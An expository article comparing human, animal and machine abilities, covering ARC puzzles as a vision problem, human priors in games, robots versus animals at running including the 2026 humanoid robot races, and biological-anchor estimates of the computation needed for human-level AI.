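A person sees an ARC grid as a picture, while a language model usually receives it as a string of symbols. Two squares that touch vertically in the picture may be 30 symbols apart in the string.

*ARC Is a Vision Problem!* (Hu, Cy and colleagues, 2025) treated the puzzles as images. The researchers trained a small vision transformer from scratch on the 400 training puzzles in the first version of ARC, plus extra examples that a program generated from them. For each new puzzle, they trained the network further on the few given pairs and on rotated, reflected and recoloured copies of them.

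They then measured how much knowledge about images helped the network. Among other things, they gave it each square's position in two dimensions. They also placed the grid at different positions on a larger canvas and enlarged it by different amounts, so that the network learned that neither place nor size changes the rule. Together these additions raised its score by 27.7 points to 54.5%, with only 18 million parameters. A combination of networks reached 60.4%, compared with a reported human average of 60.2%.

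People have this knowledge before they see their first grid, and none of it concerns a particular puzzle. If they outperform a system that lacks it, their lead may therefore come partly from evolved eyesight rather than better reasoning. One could test this by giving people the puzzles as rows of digits, so that they face the same limits as the machine.

Vision is just part of the explanation. Hu and colleagues' combined networks solved only 11.1% of ARC-AGI-2, while Frieder's program-writing system did far better on the same test. The rotated and recoloured puzzles also gave the network some of its engineers' knowledge, as the altered images did in the chick experiments.

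### Removing familiar cues from a video game

If we can't give a machine all of a person's priors, we can try to stop the person from using some of them. For *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues designed a game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and enemies, collects a key and reaches a door. They changed the game's appearance or controls without changing the shortest route to the goal. A different group of 120 people played each main version without being told the goal.

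| Change to the game | Average time to finish |
|---|---|
| **None** | 1.8 minutes |
| **Ladders need an unusual sequence of keys** | 3.6 minutes |
| **Plain blocks replace the key, door, enemies and other objects** | 4.3 minutes |
| **Empty space looks like platforms and ladders** | 4.7 minutes |
| **Misleading pictures, such as ice cream for a danger** | 6.1 minutes |
| **Empty space is disguised and no two platforms or ladders match** | 7.6 minutes |
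| **Decoy blocks hide where the objects are** | 7.7 minutes |
| **All these kinds of visual cue hidden at once** | 20 minutes |

Nearly all players fetched the key before trying the door in the original game, but only 42 of 120 did so when the key and door were both plain blocks. In the hardest version, players died about 40 times on average and moved almost at random. The true average time to finish may be longer than 20 minutes, because many people gave up.

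These players still had some priors. They knew that things fall and that the left arrow key moves a character left, and they probably expected the game to have a goal. With the normal pictures in place, turning gravity sideways or reversing the keys raised the time to about three minutes. Dubey and colleagues themselves struggled with a version that combined hidden visual cues, reversed gravity and scrambled keys, even though they had played an earlier version hundreds of times.

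The comparison with a machine is weaker than it first appears. The full game was too hard for the learning agents of the time, so the researchers tested one on a smaller version and hid one kind of cue at a time. The agent did worse only when similar things no longer looked alike, which nearly doubled the number of actions it needed. Its convolutional network tends by design to treat similar patterns in the same way, so this change also deprived the agent of a prior.

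In another small game, people needed about 3,000 actions with the cues and 6,500 without, while the agent needed about four million either way. Removing the cues cut the human advantage from roughly 1,300-fold to 600-fold. The remaining advantage could come from priors that were still usable or from a better way of learning. The experiment also doesn't separate inherited priors from learned ones. Babies have some notion of an object by two months, but people have to learn that keys open doors.

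### Giving children and machines the same tasks

The Animal-AI Environment lets researchers test machines on problems from animal psychology. An agent searches a virtual arena for food, and may have to go round a barrier or remember where the food disappeared. For a 2019 competition, developers could train their agents in the arena but didn't see the tests beforehand.

In 2022 Konstantinos Voudouris and colleagues gave some of these tests to 52 children aged 6 to 10 and compared them with 30 agents from the competition. The children and the agents did about equally well at simple navigation, and both did badly at using tools. The children were much better when they had to take a detour, find food by elimination or remember an object that had gone out of sight.

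The children and agents faced the same arenas but had very different prior experience. A six-year-old has spent years looking for things behind furniture, so the results show what these agents lacked but not why. Firestone makes a similar criticism of the project's plan to compare animals in a real playground with machines in a virtual copy, because a close physical match doesn't remove the limits on what the animals and machines can each show of their abilities.

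### Buckner's warning about the human standard

The philosopher Cameron Buckner warns of the opposite risk, that researchers will score other animals and machines against an inflated idea of what people can do. He calls this tendency "anthropofabulation". *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* argues that researchers have examined machines' results sceptically but have seldom questioned how they choose and score the human equivalent.

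On ARC, for example, *Think Visually, Reason Textually* (2025) gives human accuracy as over 97%, while Hu and colleagues cite an average of 60.2% for the benchmark's first version. The higher figure is close to the best human's score. Either can be a reasonable standard, but a machine that scores 80% would be far above the human average and still far below the higher figure.

Average human performance also depends on the test conditions. *H-ARC* (2024) notes that its participants were paid internet workers, who might have done better or worse with different pay or less time. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) adds that people often get instructions and practice trials that the model they are compared with does not. People may then outscore the model partly because they were better prepared for the test.

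### A checklist for one comparison

Suppose researchers want to compare a dog with a virtual agent at finding food that has gone behind one of two screens. They need to equalise, or at least measure, everything that could affect the result apart from the ability they are testing.

| | What could make the test unfair | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| **Body and sensors** | The dog can smell food but has trouble telling red from green. | Put the smell behind both screens, use blue and yellow, and place the agent's camera at a dog's height. |
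| **Priors** | The dog inherits a brain that selection has shaped. The agent has its designers' choices and perhaps pretraining. | List the agent's built-in knowledge, and test versions with and without pretraining. |
| **Experience** | The dog has seen many things disappear and come back. | Record the agent's training, and use an arrangement that is new to both. |
| **Instructions** | A person can tell a language model what to do, but not a dog. | Give no verbal hints, and let both find visible food a few times first. |
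| **Time** | The agent may compute for minutes between steps. | Set one time limit, and report the agent's computation. |
| **Scoring** | The agent may get more attempts, or face only the cleverest dog. | Count the first screen each one chooses, over the same number of trials, and test a group of ordinary dogs. |

How strictly researchers must control for experience depends on the claim they are testing. If they only want to know whether the agent can keep track of hidden food, it may train for as long as they like, provided it hasn't practised on the test itself. If they want to know whether it learns as efficiently as a dog, they have to count its training and, as with the foal and the robot, allow for what the dog inherits.

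Even when everything else matches, a test can be unfair if the animal and the machine are scored differently. In the test of visual relations that Kim and colleagues used, people passed a problem if they got seven pictures right in a row, while researchers scored machines by the percentage they got right. *Program synthesis performance constrained by non-linear spatial relations* (2019) notes that these scores aren't directly comparable, and converts the machine's accuracy into its chance of passing the human test. If a test allows 20 pictures, a machine with 70% accuracy has about a 38% chance of getting seven in a row, and one with 90% accuracy has a 93% chance. If the dog has to choose correctly seven times in a row to pass, the agent should too.

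## How do robots compare with animals at movement?

In August 2026 Tiangong Ultra, a humanoid robot built in Beijing, ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds, almost a second faster than Usain Bolt's world record of 9.58, according to AsiaOne's *China's record robotic strides show the limits of human speed* (2026). Two years earlier, Burden, Libby and colleagues (2024) had concluded in *Why animals can outrun robots* that animals beat robots at running on all three of the measures they considered most important. The new record changes little about that conclusion, because they counted speed on a flat track as just one part of running well.

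### Range, agility and robustness

Burden and colleagues use "running" to mean any movement on legs, including walking and jumping. They judge a runner by its range, agility and robustness.

Range is how far a runner can go on its own in a given environment. It depends on how much energy the runner carries and on its cost of transport:

cost of transport = energy used ÷ (weight × distance)

A robot called Ranger walked 65 km on a single battery charge, using about half as much energy per kilogram and per kilometer as a walking human. The walk took 31 hours on a smooth track, and a small rock could have made the robot fall.

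RAIBO2, a four-legged robot from South Korea, ran a marathon on one charge in 4 hours and 20 minutes, slightly faster than the average human runner, as Krywko reports in *Watch a robot dog run a marathon faster than the average human*. Its cost of transport was 0.25, which means it used about 2.5 joules to carry each kilogram one metre. The cost of transport for a person is 0.37.

People still have far more range, because fat stores so much energy for its weight. A robot as efficient as RAIBO2, with a typical robot battery, would need about 13% of its mass to be battery to finish a marathon. Fat weighing less than 0.5% of a human runner's body weight holds enough energy for the same distance. Someone with 18% body fat therefore carries enough energy for about 40 marathons, although muscles can't run on fat alone at racing speed.

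In 2024, the fastest robots were almost as fast as animals their own size on even ground, but animals were still faster at every size, and their lead was larger on loose or uneven ground. Some robots could jump very high by storing energy in springs, though animals of similar mass jumped higher.

Robustness is how well a runner keeps its range and agility when its body or surroundings change. A horse can run from birth to adulthood, even as its mass increases 20-fold. Rhinoceros beetles can carry 30 times their own weight without tiring. Many lizards shed their tails, and many insects shed legs, to distract a predator while they escape. Robots lose much of their range and agility if they carry a heavy load or damage a leg. Burden and colleagues admit that robustness is very hard to quantify, so they mostly rely on examples.

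### Do animals have better parts?

One possible explanation is that animals have better parts. To test this, Burden and colleagues compared five systems that every runner needs: power, frame, actuation (muscles or motors), sensing and control. They considered only technology already used in a self-contained running robot. The table shows some of the figures from Burden (2024), *Supplementary Materials for Why animals can outrun robots*.

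| | Animals | Machines |
|---|---|---|
| **Stored energy (kWh per kg)** | 6.7 (fat) | 0.2 (battery), 2.7 (petrol) |
| **Sustained power supply (kW per kg)** | 1.2 | 10.9 (battery), 0.2 (petrol engine) |
| **Refuelling rate (kW per kg)** | 0.8 (human) | 0.2 (battery), 28,500 (petrol) |
| **Frame stiffness ÷ density (MPa m³/kg)** | under 10 (bone, insect cuticle) | 71 (carbon fibre) |
| **Frame strength ÷ density (kPa m³/kg)** | under 90 (bone, insect cuticle) | 516 (carbon fibre) |
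| **Peak torque, or turning force (Nm per kg)** | 6–133 (muscle) | 14–164 (electric motor) |
| **Mechanical power (W per kg)** | 50–350 (muscle) | 1,000–10,000 (electric motor) |
| **Light sensors** | 100 million (human eye) | 100 million (phone camera) |
| **Signal delay (share of one leg swing)** | 0.4% (nerve) | 0.0005% (network cable) |
| **Neurons** | 1 million–86 billion | 10,000–1 million |

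The clearest advantage animals have over robots is fat. Burden and colleagues write that it holds about 50 times as much useful energy per kilogram as a battery, though the more detailed figures in their supplement give a ratio of about 31. Animals lose part of this advantage because muscle turns only about 30% of the energy it receives into movement, while a good electric motor can exceed 90%. However, motors in a walking robot rarely work under conditions that allow such high efficiency. Krywko reports that RAIBO2's designers found that a walking robot loses about two-thirds of its energy as heat in the motors and their electronics.

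Carbon fibre is far stiffer and stronger for its weight than bone. Tendon stores more elastic energy per kilogram than carbon fibre, but Kevlar and rubber store even more.

Animals also have many more touch and strain sensors than robots. According to the review, people have about 200,000 touch receptors and 50,000 stretch receptors, though the supplement's figures are a tenth of these. Either way, people have far more sensors than a robot, which typically has fewer than 100 joint-angle sensors. A person can lose some receptors and hardly notice, while a robot may depend on every one of its sensors.

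The difference in neurons is harder to interpret. The machine figures are for chips that imitate the electrical pulses of real neurons, but most robot controllers are ordinary neural networks, which can have billions of parameters when they run on graphics processors. It is also unclear how much of its brain an animal needs for running, since some parasitic wasps fly, feed and find hosts with fewer than 400 neurons.

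### Putting the parts together

Burden and colleagues conclude that differences in parts explain only some of the gap between robots and animals. They imagine a cyborg built from the best parts, with fat for fuel, a carbon-fibre frame, muscles, sensors all over its body, cables for nerves and an enormous neural network. They suspect that the runner would not come close to an animal's agility or robustness, even in a simulation where frames never break, motors are ideal and the controller has perfect information and almost unlimited computing power. They infer that engineers don't yet know how to combine good parts into a good runner.

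The central step in this argument is a guess, because nobody has built the cyborg, even in simulation. But Burden's supplement contains better evidence for the conclusion. An electric motor alone can deliver 1,000 to 10,000 watts per kilogram, but it spins too fast and with too little torque to drive a leg. Engineers add gears to increase the torque, then a spring to protect the gears when the foot hits the ground. Three complete joints of this kind deliver only 94, 329 and 426 watts per kilogram, about the same as muscle, so most of the motor's advantage is lost once it is part of a leg.

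The review names four obstacles to better integration. Engineers lack good measures of agility and robustness, so they can't systematically improve either. Parts impose trade-offs on one another, as the motor and gears do. Combined parts behave in ways that none of them does alone, and engineers often discover this only after building the whole machine. Lastly, there are too many possible combinations to try. A robot with 20 design choices and ten options for each has 10²⁰ possible designs, not counting the different ways to control it.

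Burden and colleagues recommend that engineers work on small groups of parts that perform one function together, such as a joint with its motor, spring, sensors and basic controller. The four-legged robot RAIBO2 suggests how much this kind of work can achieve. It can travel about three times as far on a charge as other four-legged robots, without any exotic parts. Its designers made the legs lighter and used the weight they saved for a bigger battery, chose motors that needed less current for the same torque, and trained the controller in simulation to put the feet down softly without slipping.

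### What the races of 2026 tested

Humanoid robots became much faster runners between 2025 and 2026. At the first World Humanoid Robot Games, in 2025, the best time for 100 metres was over 12 seconds, according to Global Times' *Tiangong Ultra resets 100m mark at 8.64s* (2026). At the second Games, Tiangong Ultra robots ran it in 9.39 seconds on the opening day, 8.86 three days later and 8.64 in the final. Gil (2026) reports in *The Robots Beat Usain Bolt, Then Met Their Match* that another robot ran 400 metres in 38.15 seconds, compared with a human record of 43.03.

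Robots also beat the human record for the half-marathon, which is 57:20. In Beijing in April 2026, a robot called Lightning, made by the phone company Honor, finished in 50:26, according to Xinhua's *Humanoid robot beats men's 100m world record in Beijing* (2026). The previous year's winning robot took two hours and 40 minutes.

Fast animals are still well ahead. In 2012 a cheetah called Sarah, from Cincinnati Zoo, ran 100 metres in 5.95 seconds.

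| | Distance | Average speed |
|---|---|---|
| **Usain Bolt** | 100 m | 37.6 km/h |
| **Tiangong Ultra** | 100 m | 41.7 km/h |
| **Sarah the cheetah** | 100 m | 60.5 km/h |
| **Fastest human half-marathon** | 21.1 km | 22.1 km/h |
| **Lightning** | 21.1 km | 25.1 km/h |
| **Pronghorn antelope** | 11 km | about 65 km/h |

People are slow runners for animals of their size, so a robot that beats Usain Bolt has met a low standard for sprinting. Four legs may give the cheetah and the pronghorn an advantage, but an ostrich can reach about 70 km/h on two.

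Tiangong Ultra also ran differently from Bolt. AsiaOne reports that it started upright, without blocks, and in its first record run it stood still for almost a second after the signal. The sports scientist Iain Hunter estimated that Bolt would have reached the five-metre mark nearly two seconds before the robot. The robot then made up the time by taking very fast steps, more than 50 compared with Bolt's 41. Bolt, like all sprinters, slowed over the last 20 metres as he tired, but the robot held its top speed until it hit a padded wall.

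Stopping was a problem for the other robots too. Randolph reports in *The humanoid robot ‘Olympics’ is as ridiculous as it is impressive* that most of those in the opening 100 metres crashed into the wall and one caught fire. Xinhua's *Programmed to win, built to push the limits* (2026) describes robots collapsing one by one after the final, and helpers carrying some away on stretchers. A cheetah that broke its legs while stopping after a chase would soon starve. Natural selection acts on performance in the whole hunt, including turning and stopping, whereas the organisers of a 100-metre race record only the time.

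The half-marathon was a better test of reliability, especially of cooling. Robots could already run fast over short distances, but their motors overheated over longer ones. Honor solved this with a liquid cooling system adapted from its phones, according to Scientific American's *A robot ran a half marathon faster than a human* (2026). The robots ran on a separate course that their teams had mapped and rehearsed, with support crews following them. Lightning still hit a barricade and fell, and its handlers had to stand it back up. Only 38% of the entries ran without a remote pilot.

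### Why roboticists were unimpressed

Rodney Brooks, who once ranked skills by how long evolution took to produce them, called the half-marathon "a stupid publicity stunt" and compared it to racing horses against cars. He told Scientific American that the robots could not run safely near people and knew the route in advance, whereas "people just do a marathon". He exaggerates a little, since human runners also follow a marked course with marshals and drinks, but a human runner can avoid someone who steps into the road.

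Brooks also thinks that spectators draw the wrong conclusion from a fast time. Someone who runs a half-marathon in under an hour almost certainly has good balance and eyesight, and can probably climb stairs and carry shopping. Every healthy person has these abilities, so a person's race time is evidence of more than running ability. But an engineer can build a machine that has only one of them. Lightning, for example, has huge motors at the hips and knees but small arms, and Honor lengthened its legs by 10 cm before the Games in August, as Popa (2026) notes in *A humanoid robot just beat Usain Bolt's 100m record*.

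Other roboticists were less critical. Alan Fern, who helped build the two-legged robot Cassie, credited the half-marathon times to engineering and investment rather than a scientific advance. He said a robot that could find its way through a crowded market it had never seen would have interested him more. Jonathan Hurst, who worked with Fern on Cassie, compared such criticism to complaining that the first cars couldn't fly. Cassie ran 5 km outdoors in 2021 with a controller trained by reinforcement learning, and Hurst thinks it was the first two-legged robot to do so. He pointed out that teams around the world can now repeat this at a fraction of the cost.

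Dennis Hong, an engineer at the University of California, Los Angeles, called the 8.86-second run a significant milestone because balance, control and impact forces all become harder to manage at higher speeds. He told ABC News that the harder questions are whether robots can stop safely, notice unexpected obstacles and keep working after a mistake (*A Chinese humanoid robot sets a new 100-meter sprint record*, 2026).

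### Housework and other work with the hands

The Games also included 21 events based on jobs in factories, hotels, shops and homes. Eight of them required robots to use their hands skilfully, for example to open lids, connect cables or pick up beans with tweezers. AsiaOne's *Robots can outrun humans, but can they plug in a cable?* (2026) called such tasks "the real test". Gil reports that a robot generally got full credit for a task it completed by itself, but only half if a person controlled it remotely, which suggests that the organisers expected many robots to need help. China's *People's Daily* wrote during the Games that housekeeping and caregiving robots were still in a pilot phase.

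Developers usually train robots for this work with demonstrations, in which a person controls the robot remotely while a computer records the camera images and movements. Physical Intelligence, an American company, trained its 2025 model, π0.5, on about 400 hours of recordings from around 100 homes, along with other robot data and material from the web. A robot running the model could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes it had never entered, though it often made mistakes. Later that year the company also let robots practise and gave them corrections, which roughly halved the failure rate on tasks such as making espresso and folding laundry. Another company, Generalist AI, trained a model on 270,000 hours of recordings, about three times as many hours as a 16-year-old has been awake.

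Long chores are difficult partly because mistakes accumulate. If a robot has a 95% chance of completing each of 20 steps, and one failure ruins the job, it will finish only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). To finish 99% of the time, it needs a 99.95% chance of completing each step. People drop things too, but they pick them up and continue. If the robot could recover from half of its failures, it would finish 60% of the time without becoming more precise.

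The BEHAVIOR Challenge of 2025 tested robots on long household chores in simulation. Teams received 10,000 demonstrations of 50 tasks, about 1,200 hours in all, and the winning program scored 26%, including partial credit for unfinished tasks. In June 2026, Patel still judged in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that even millions of hours of demonstrations had not been enough for complex, open-ended work.

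### A person at the controls

Patel points out that someone can learn to operate almost any humanoid or robot arm remotely within hours. If a person can do a job through a robot's own cameras and motors, the robot's body is good enough for that job, and automating it only requires better control. Patel concludes that robotics is not yet a gigantic industry because AI learns so much less efficiently than people do.

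The BEHAVIOR Challenge is a good test of the claim about bodies because the people who recorded the demonstrations completed the tasks using the same virtual robot that the programs had to control. Its arms, hands and cameras were therefore adequate, and the low score must come from the programs. Yanran Ding, a roboticist at the University of Michigan, told Scientific American that for running robots, too, "the limit is no longer the hardware".

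Hardware can still limit what a robot does. Operators demonstrate tasks their robot can do, so the recordings don't show how many it can't do. Most operators also work with little or no sense of touch. If someone takes three times as long to tie a knot through a robot as with their own fingers, the robot and its controls cause at least part of the delay. Better hands might also make a task easier to learn, even when a skilled operator can manage without them, just as someone who can type in thick gloves would have learned faster with bare hands.

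Patel's evidence on learning efficiency is weaker. Before the first lesson, the operator knows what a cup is, how it will fall and how hard to grip it. The operator needs only a few hours of practice to learn how the controls move the robot's arm, but learned everything else over many years or inherited it. A fairer comparison would begin with a robot that has mastered many tasks with one arm, then measure how much practice it needs with a different arm.

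The argument also applies less well to legs. Nobody balances a running robot by remote control, because a person would react too slowly and have too many joints to manage. The robot's own program places the feet while the operator chooses the direction. RAIBO2 ran its marathon this way, with a person steering because the robot had a camera but no software to interpret the road.

The half-marathon happened to allow a comparison between computer and human steering. A second Lightning robot, controlled remotely by a person, finished in 48:19, according to The Next Web's *A humanoid robot just beat the human half-marathon world record* (2026). The autonomous one took only 4% longer, even with its fall. However, each robot ran only once, and a human pilot could add little on a mapped course without crowds. The difference would probably be far larger in Fern's crowded market.

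### Bodies that make control easier

A body's physical design can help control its movement. In 1990 the engineer Tad McGeer described a two-legged machine that could walk down a gentle slope without motors, sensors or a computer. Each leg swings forward like a pendulum while the other supports the weight, and the slope replaces the energy lost whenever a foot hits the ground. McGeer in effect built the controller into the lengths and weights of the machine's parts and the curve of its feet. With the right proportions, the machine recovers from a small stumble over the next few steps.

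The slope also shows how little energy walking requires. A machine of weight *W* that walks a distance *d* down a slope of angle γ descends by *d* sin γ, which releases *W* × *d* × sin γ of energy. Dividing by *W* × *d* gives its cost of transport, sin γ, which is about 0.05 on a slope of three degrees.

In 2005 Steve Collins and colleagues added small motors to passive walkers so that they could walk on level ground. One used about as much energy as a person, relative to its weight and the distance it walked. The team estimated that ASIMO, Honda's humanoid robot, used about 16 times as much. Burden's supplement connects ASIMO's stiff gait and high energy use with its high-ratio gears, which have no springs to soften them. But ASIMO could climb stairs, while machines based on passive walkers generally needed smooth ground. Animals can both swing their legs efficiently and cross rough ground.

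If a body helps to control itself, its controller has less to learn. Collins and colleagues described another robot, with a body based on a passive walker, that learned to walk in about 20 minutes. The robot in *A Walk in the Park* took about as long 17 years later, with much better algorithms.

Agrim Gupta and colleagues (2021) studied this effect on a larger scale in *Embodied intelligence via learning and evolution*. They evolved simulated animals with a head and up to ten cylindrical limbs. A mutation could add or remove a limb, or change a limb's length, density, joints or strength. Each new animal learned to control its body by reinforcement learning, and its fitness was the reward it earned after a fixed amount of practice. The animals competed in repeated tournaments of four, and the winner of each produced a mutated offspring. The offspring inherited its parent's body plan but nothing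 its parent had learned.

After about ten generations, animals needed roughly half as much practice to perform equally well. This is the Baldwin effect again, except that the body changed rather than the brain's starting connections. A body plan takes up very little space in a genome, so evolution could easily pass on this kind of advantage. The evolved bodies also tended to be more stable when left alone and to use less energy, although Gupta and colleagues didn't select for either trait.

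Some of the animals evolved on flat ground, some on hills and obstacles, and some had to push a box across rough ground. Gupta and colleagues then gave the best bodies from each group new brains and eight new tasks, such as climbing a slope or moving a ball. The bodies from the harder environments generally learned these tasks faster and performed them better. Since every brain started with random parameters and used the same learning method, the difference must have come from the bodies.

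These results make it harder to judge an animal's learning method from how quickly it learns to move. If a puppy learns to run over rocks faster than a robot dog does, the puppy may have a brain that learns better, a brain better prepared by evolution, or springier legs. Researchers could separate these explanations by training one learning method on several bodies, as Gupta and colleagues did. Their experiment doesn't measure how much real animals gain from their bodies, though, because the simulated bodies had rigid limbs and no muscles or tendons.

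### Where animals are a useful standard

Engineers have little reason to treat animals as a target for most individual parts. Carbon fibre already outperforms bone, and cables carry signals far faster than nerves. Fat is an exception, since a robot with a similarly dense energy store could work for days.

People put legs on robots so that they can go where wheels cannot. In those places, a mountain goat or a dog shows what is possible and sets a demanding level of performance, whether or not the robot moves in the same way. Top speed on a track isn't a very informative standard for legged robots, although cheetahs and ostriches still set one, because a car is faster than any of them.

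Cost of transport is useful because it applies to runners of any size, but it is measured differently for people and robots. A person's figure includes the energy lost in turning food into movement, while a robot's usually starts with the electricity in its battery and leaves out losses at the power station.

Engineers have the most to learn from animals about robustness, but it needs better measures. Researchers could record how much of its normal speed a runner keeps when conditions change. Suppose a dog runs at 10 metres per second on grass and 8 on sand, while a robot runs at 4 and 1. The dog keeps 80% of its speed and the robot 25%. Comparing percentages is fair even though the dog is faster to begin with. Researchers could do the same with a heavy load, a damaged leg or a sudden obstacle.

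For manual skill, the best standard may be a person operating the same robot. The person and the program have the same fingers, cameras and motors, so a difference in their success rates comes from how they control them. Comparing the operator with someone using their own hands would show how much the robot's body and the operator's controls still limit performance. Competitions like the Games, which already accept attempts by both programs and operators, could publish scores for all three.

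## Can evolution's history tell us how much computing AI needs?

People also use evolution to estimate when AI could match human intelligence as a whole. Natural selection produced intelligent animals without a designer, so engineers who carry out a search of similar size ought to succeed too. If that is right, we can use the history of life to roughly estimate how much computation human-level AI would need.

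### From a proof of possibility to a budget

Moravec argued in 1976 that the existence of several kinds of intelligent animal should give engineers "great confidence" that they could produce intelligence soon. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers made the argument more formal. His premises were that evolution produced human intelligence by mechanical means, and that if evolution can do this, people can probably build human-level AI before long.

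Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, distinguish two arguments from evolution for the feasibility of AI. The argument from problem difficulty is that if blind selection found intelligence, finding it can't be extremely hard, so clever engineers will manage it too. This argument needs no estimate of computing power, but its optimism about engineers needs support from something other than evolution. The argument from evolutionary algorithms is that engineers could run artificial evolution on a fast enough computer. For this argument, we can ask how fast the computer must be.

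Shulman and Bostrom started with 10¹⁹ insects and assumed each had 100,000 neurons, like a fruit fly. They multiplied the total by ten to cover other animals, which made 10²⁵ neurons. Depending on the detail required, simulating one neuron takes from about 1 FLOP per second to about 10 billion, where a FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer. Simulating all the neurons for a billion years would therefore take between 3 × 10⁴¹ and 3 × 10⁵¹ FLOP. (They give the result as a speed, 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOP per second for a year, but the low end should be 10³⁴ given their inputs.) They concluded that even another century of steady growth in computer speed would not be enough to run this simulation without large reductions in the computation needed.

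### Cotra's estimate

The best-known estimate is by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, tried to predict when a developer could afford to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She considered six "anchors", or ways of using biology to guess how much computation the training would take. Her evolution anchor is the computation of all animals' nervous systems since the first neurons:

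10¹⁶ seconds × 10²¹ animals × 10⁴ FLOP per second per animal = 10⁴¹ FLOP

Neurons appeared about 600 million years ago. The number of animals is an estimate for nematodes, a group of tiny worms. One species, *C. elegans*, has about 7,500 synapses, so 10⁴ FLOP per second allows roughly one operation per synapse per second. Nematodes are so numerous that their total of 10²⁵ FLOP per second slightly exceeds the 7 × 10²⁴ for seven billion human brains at 10¹⁵ each, and for most of the period there were no people. Cotra therefore treats the average ancestor as something like a nematode.

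Doubling any input doubles the total, but some inputs are much less certain than others.

| Input | Cotra's value | Alternative | New total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Time** | 10¹⁶ seconds | 2 × 10¹⁶ (600 million years, rounded less) | 2 × 10⁴¹ |
| **Animals alive at once** | 10²¹ | 10²⁰ to 10²² (the range for nematodes) | 10⁴⁰ to 10⁴² |
| **FLOP per second per animal** | 10⁴ | 3 × 10⁵ (302 neurons at 1,000 each) | 3 × 10⁴² |
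| **FLOP per second per animal** | 10⁴ | 4 × 10⁸ (302 neurons in realistic electrical detail) | 4 × 10⁴⁵ |

The last two rows use Shulman and Bostrom's figures for simulating a neuron. Fossils and genetic dating can date the first neurons to within a factor of about two, but they can't show how much of a neuron's activity a computer has to reproduce.

### The computation of one lifetime

Erdil estimates how much computation a single brain does while it learns. He assumes that it has 100 trillion synapses, that each fires between 1 and 100 times a second, and that each firing is worth about one operation. That gives 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, similar to one H100, a chip that companies use to train AI. Thirty years is roughly a billion seconds, so the total by age 30 is 10²³ to 10²⁵ FLOP. Cotra uses the same method and gets 10²⁴ FLOP, which is 10¹⁷ times smaller than her figure for evolution.

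The two figures differ so much because they include different computation. According to *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*, the lifetime estimate is based on the assumption that most of the computation needed to produce intelligence goes into learning, while the evolution estimate is based on the assumption that most of it goes into finding a brain that can learn. A company that already had the design of a baby's brain would need only the computation of one lifetime, but a company that started with a few dozen randomly connected neurons might need the computation of the whole evolutionary search.

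Cotra did not think 10²⁴ FLOP would be enough. Human technology usually costs far more to make than its natural counterpart, and engineers might need extra computation to give a machine the priors that babies inherit. AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft, had already trained on the equivalent of 10,000 lifetimes. She therefore raised the lifetime estimate about a thousandfold, to 10²⁷. She later raised it again, to around 10²⁸, because companies could already afford the smaller amounts and none had produced transformative AI.

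Even then, she gave only 5% probability to the lifetime anchor and 10% to the evolution anchor. Most of the rest went to the four anchors that fell between those two, mainly the ones based on a network about the size of a brain. She left a 10% chance that training would take more computation than any of the six anchors implied.

### Costs that engineers could avoid

Selection favours intelligence only where it helps animals leave more offspring. Shulman and Bostrom point out that a better brain may use more energy and take longer to mature. In a very dangerous environment, an animal may die before it benefits from a greater ability to learn. Selection also acts on many other traits, such as those involved in the contest between immune systems and parasites, and lethal mutations keep recurring. Engineers could avoid these problems by using a series of gradually harder intelligence tests instead.

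Nobody knows how much computation this would save. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that it could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). The largest of these savings would reduce Cotra's figure to 10¹⁶ FLOP, about what a human brain does in ten seconds. Because the savings are so uncertain, her original figure is nearly useless as a forecast.

Cotra agrees that engineers could improve on natural selection. The number of worms depends on how many the soil and sea can feed, not on how many a search for intelligence needs. If a millionth as many animals were enough, the total would fall to 10³⁵ FLOP. She also notes that training AlphaStar took about 10²³ FLOP, which by her count is less than evolution used in one second. If AI training were only as efficient as evolution, AlphaStar should have been no more capable than the first jellyfish-like animals with neurons.

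### The missing world

The figure could also be too low, because it leaves out the computing needed to simulate what the neurons respond to. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, compares the problem to training AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The computer has to keep track of the board as well as run the network. Rerunning evolution would likewise require simulating the animals' surroundings and the bodies they use to sense and act.

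The computation needed to simulate an environment depends almost entirely on the level of detail. In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt calculate that running Minecraft, a video game set in a world of blocks, for a billion years would take 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. A simulation of the atmosphere would take about 4 × 10²⁹. Both are negligible next to Cotra's estimate of 10⁴¹ FLOP, but one copy of Minecraft couldn't hold 10²¹ worms. If every worm needed its own copy, the total would be 5 × 10⁴⁸ FLOP. If worms could share copies, doubling Cotra's estimate would allow one copy for every 25 square metres of the Earth's surface. Ahuja and Schmidt also report an estimate of 10⁶⁰ FLOP for simulating life atom by atom.

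Shulman and Bostrom doubt that a close copy of nature is the best place to evolve intelligence. Designers could build an artificial world that focuses on reasoning and leaves out most of the weather. But no one has shown how simple a world could be and still lead to general intelligence. Cotra adds that simulating the DNA of early animals might take more computation than simulating their few neurons. Although she expected savings, she left her estimate at 10⁴¹, partly to compensate roughly for such omissions.

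Erdil has also tried to put an upper limit on the total, starting with the energy the Earth receives from the sun. Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information. After allowing for real systems' inefficiency and for energy that evolution didn't use, he arrived at 10⁴⁵ FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt instead assumed that living things turn energy into computation no better than the human body does, and got 2 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP. Their method may cover all the computation in brains, but they acknowledge that it probably leaves out the computation needed to simulate the environment.

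### Would we notice if intelligence were a fluke?

All these figures concern one planet where intelligence evolved, and we could not have found ourselves on a planet where it didn't. Shulman and Bostrom contrast a universe where most planets with life eventually produce human-level intelligence with a universe where only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ does. In both, every civilisation will find that intelligence evolved on its own planet. Because of this observation-selection effect, we can't infer from our existence alone that intelligence was easy to evolve. If it takes a million planets like Earth to produce one civilisation, engineers who rerun evolution should expect to need a million attempts, or 10⁴⁷ FLOP.

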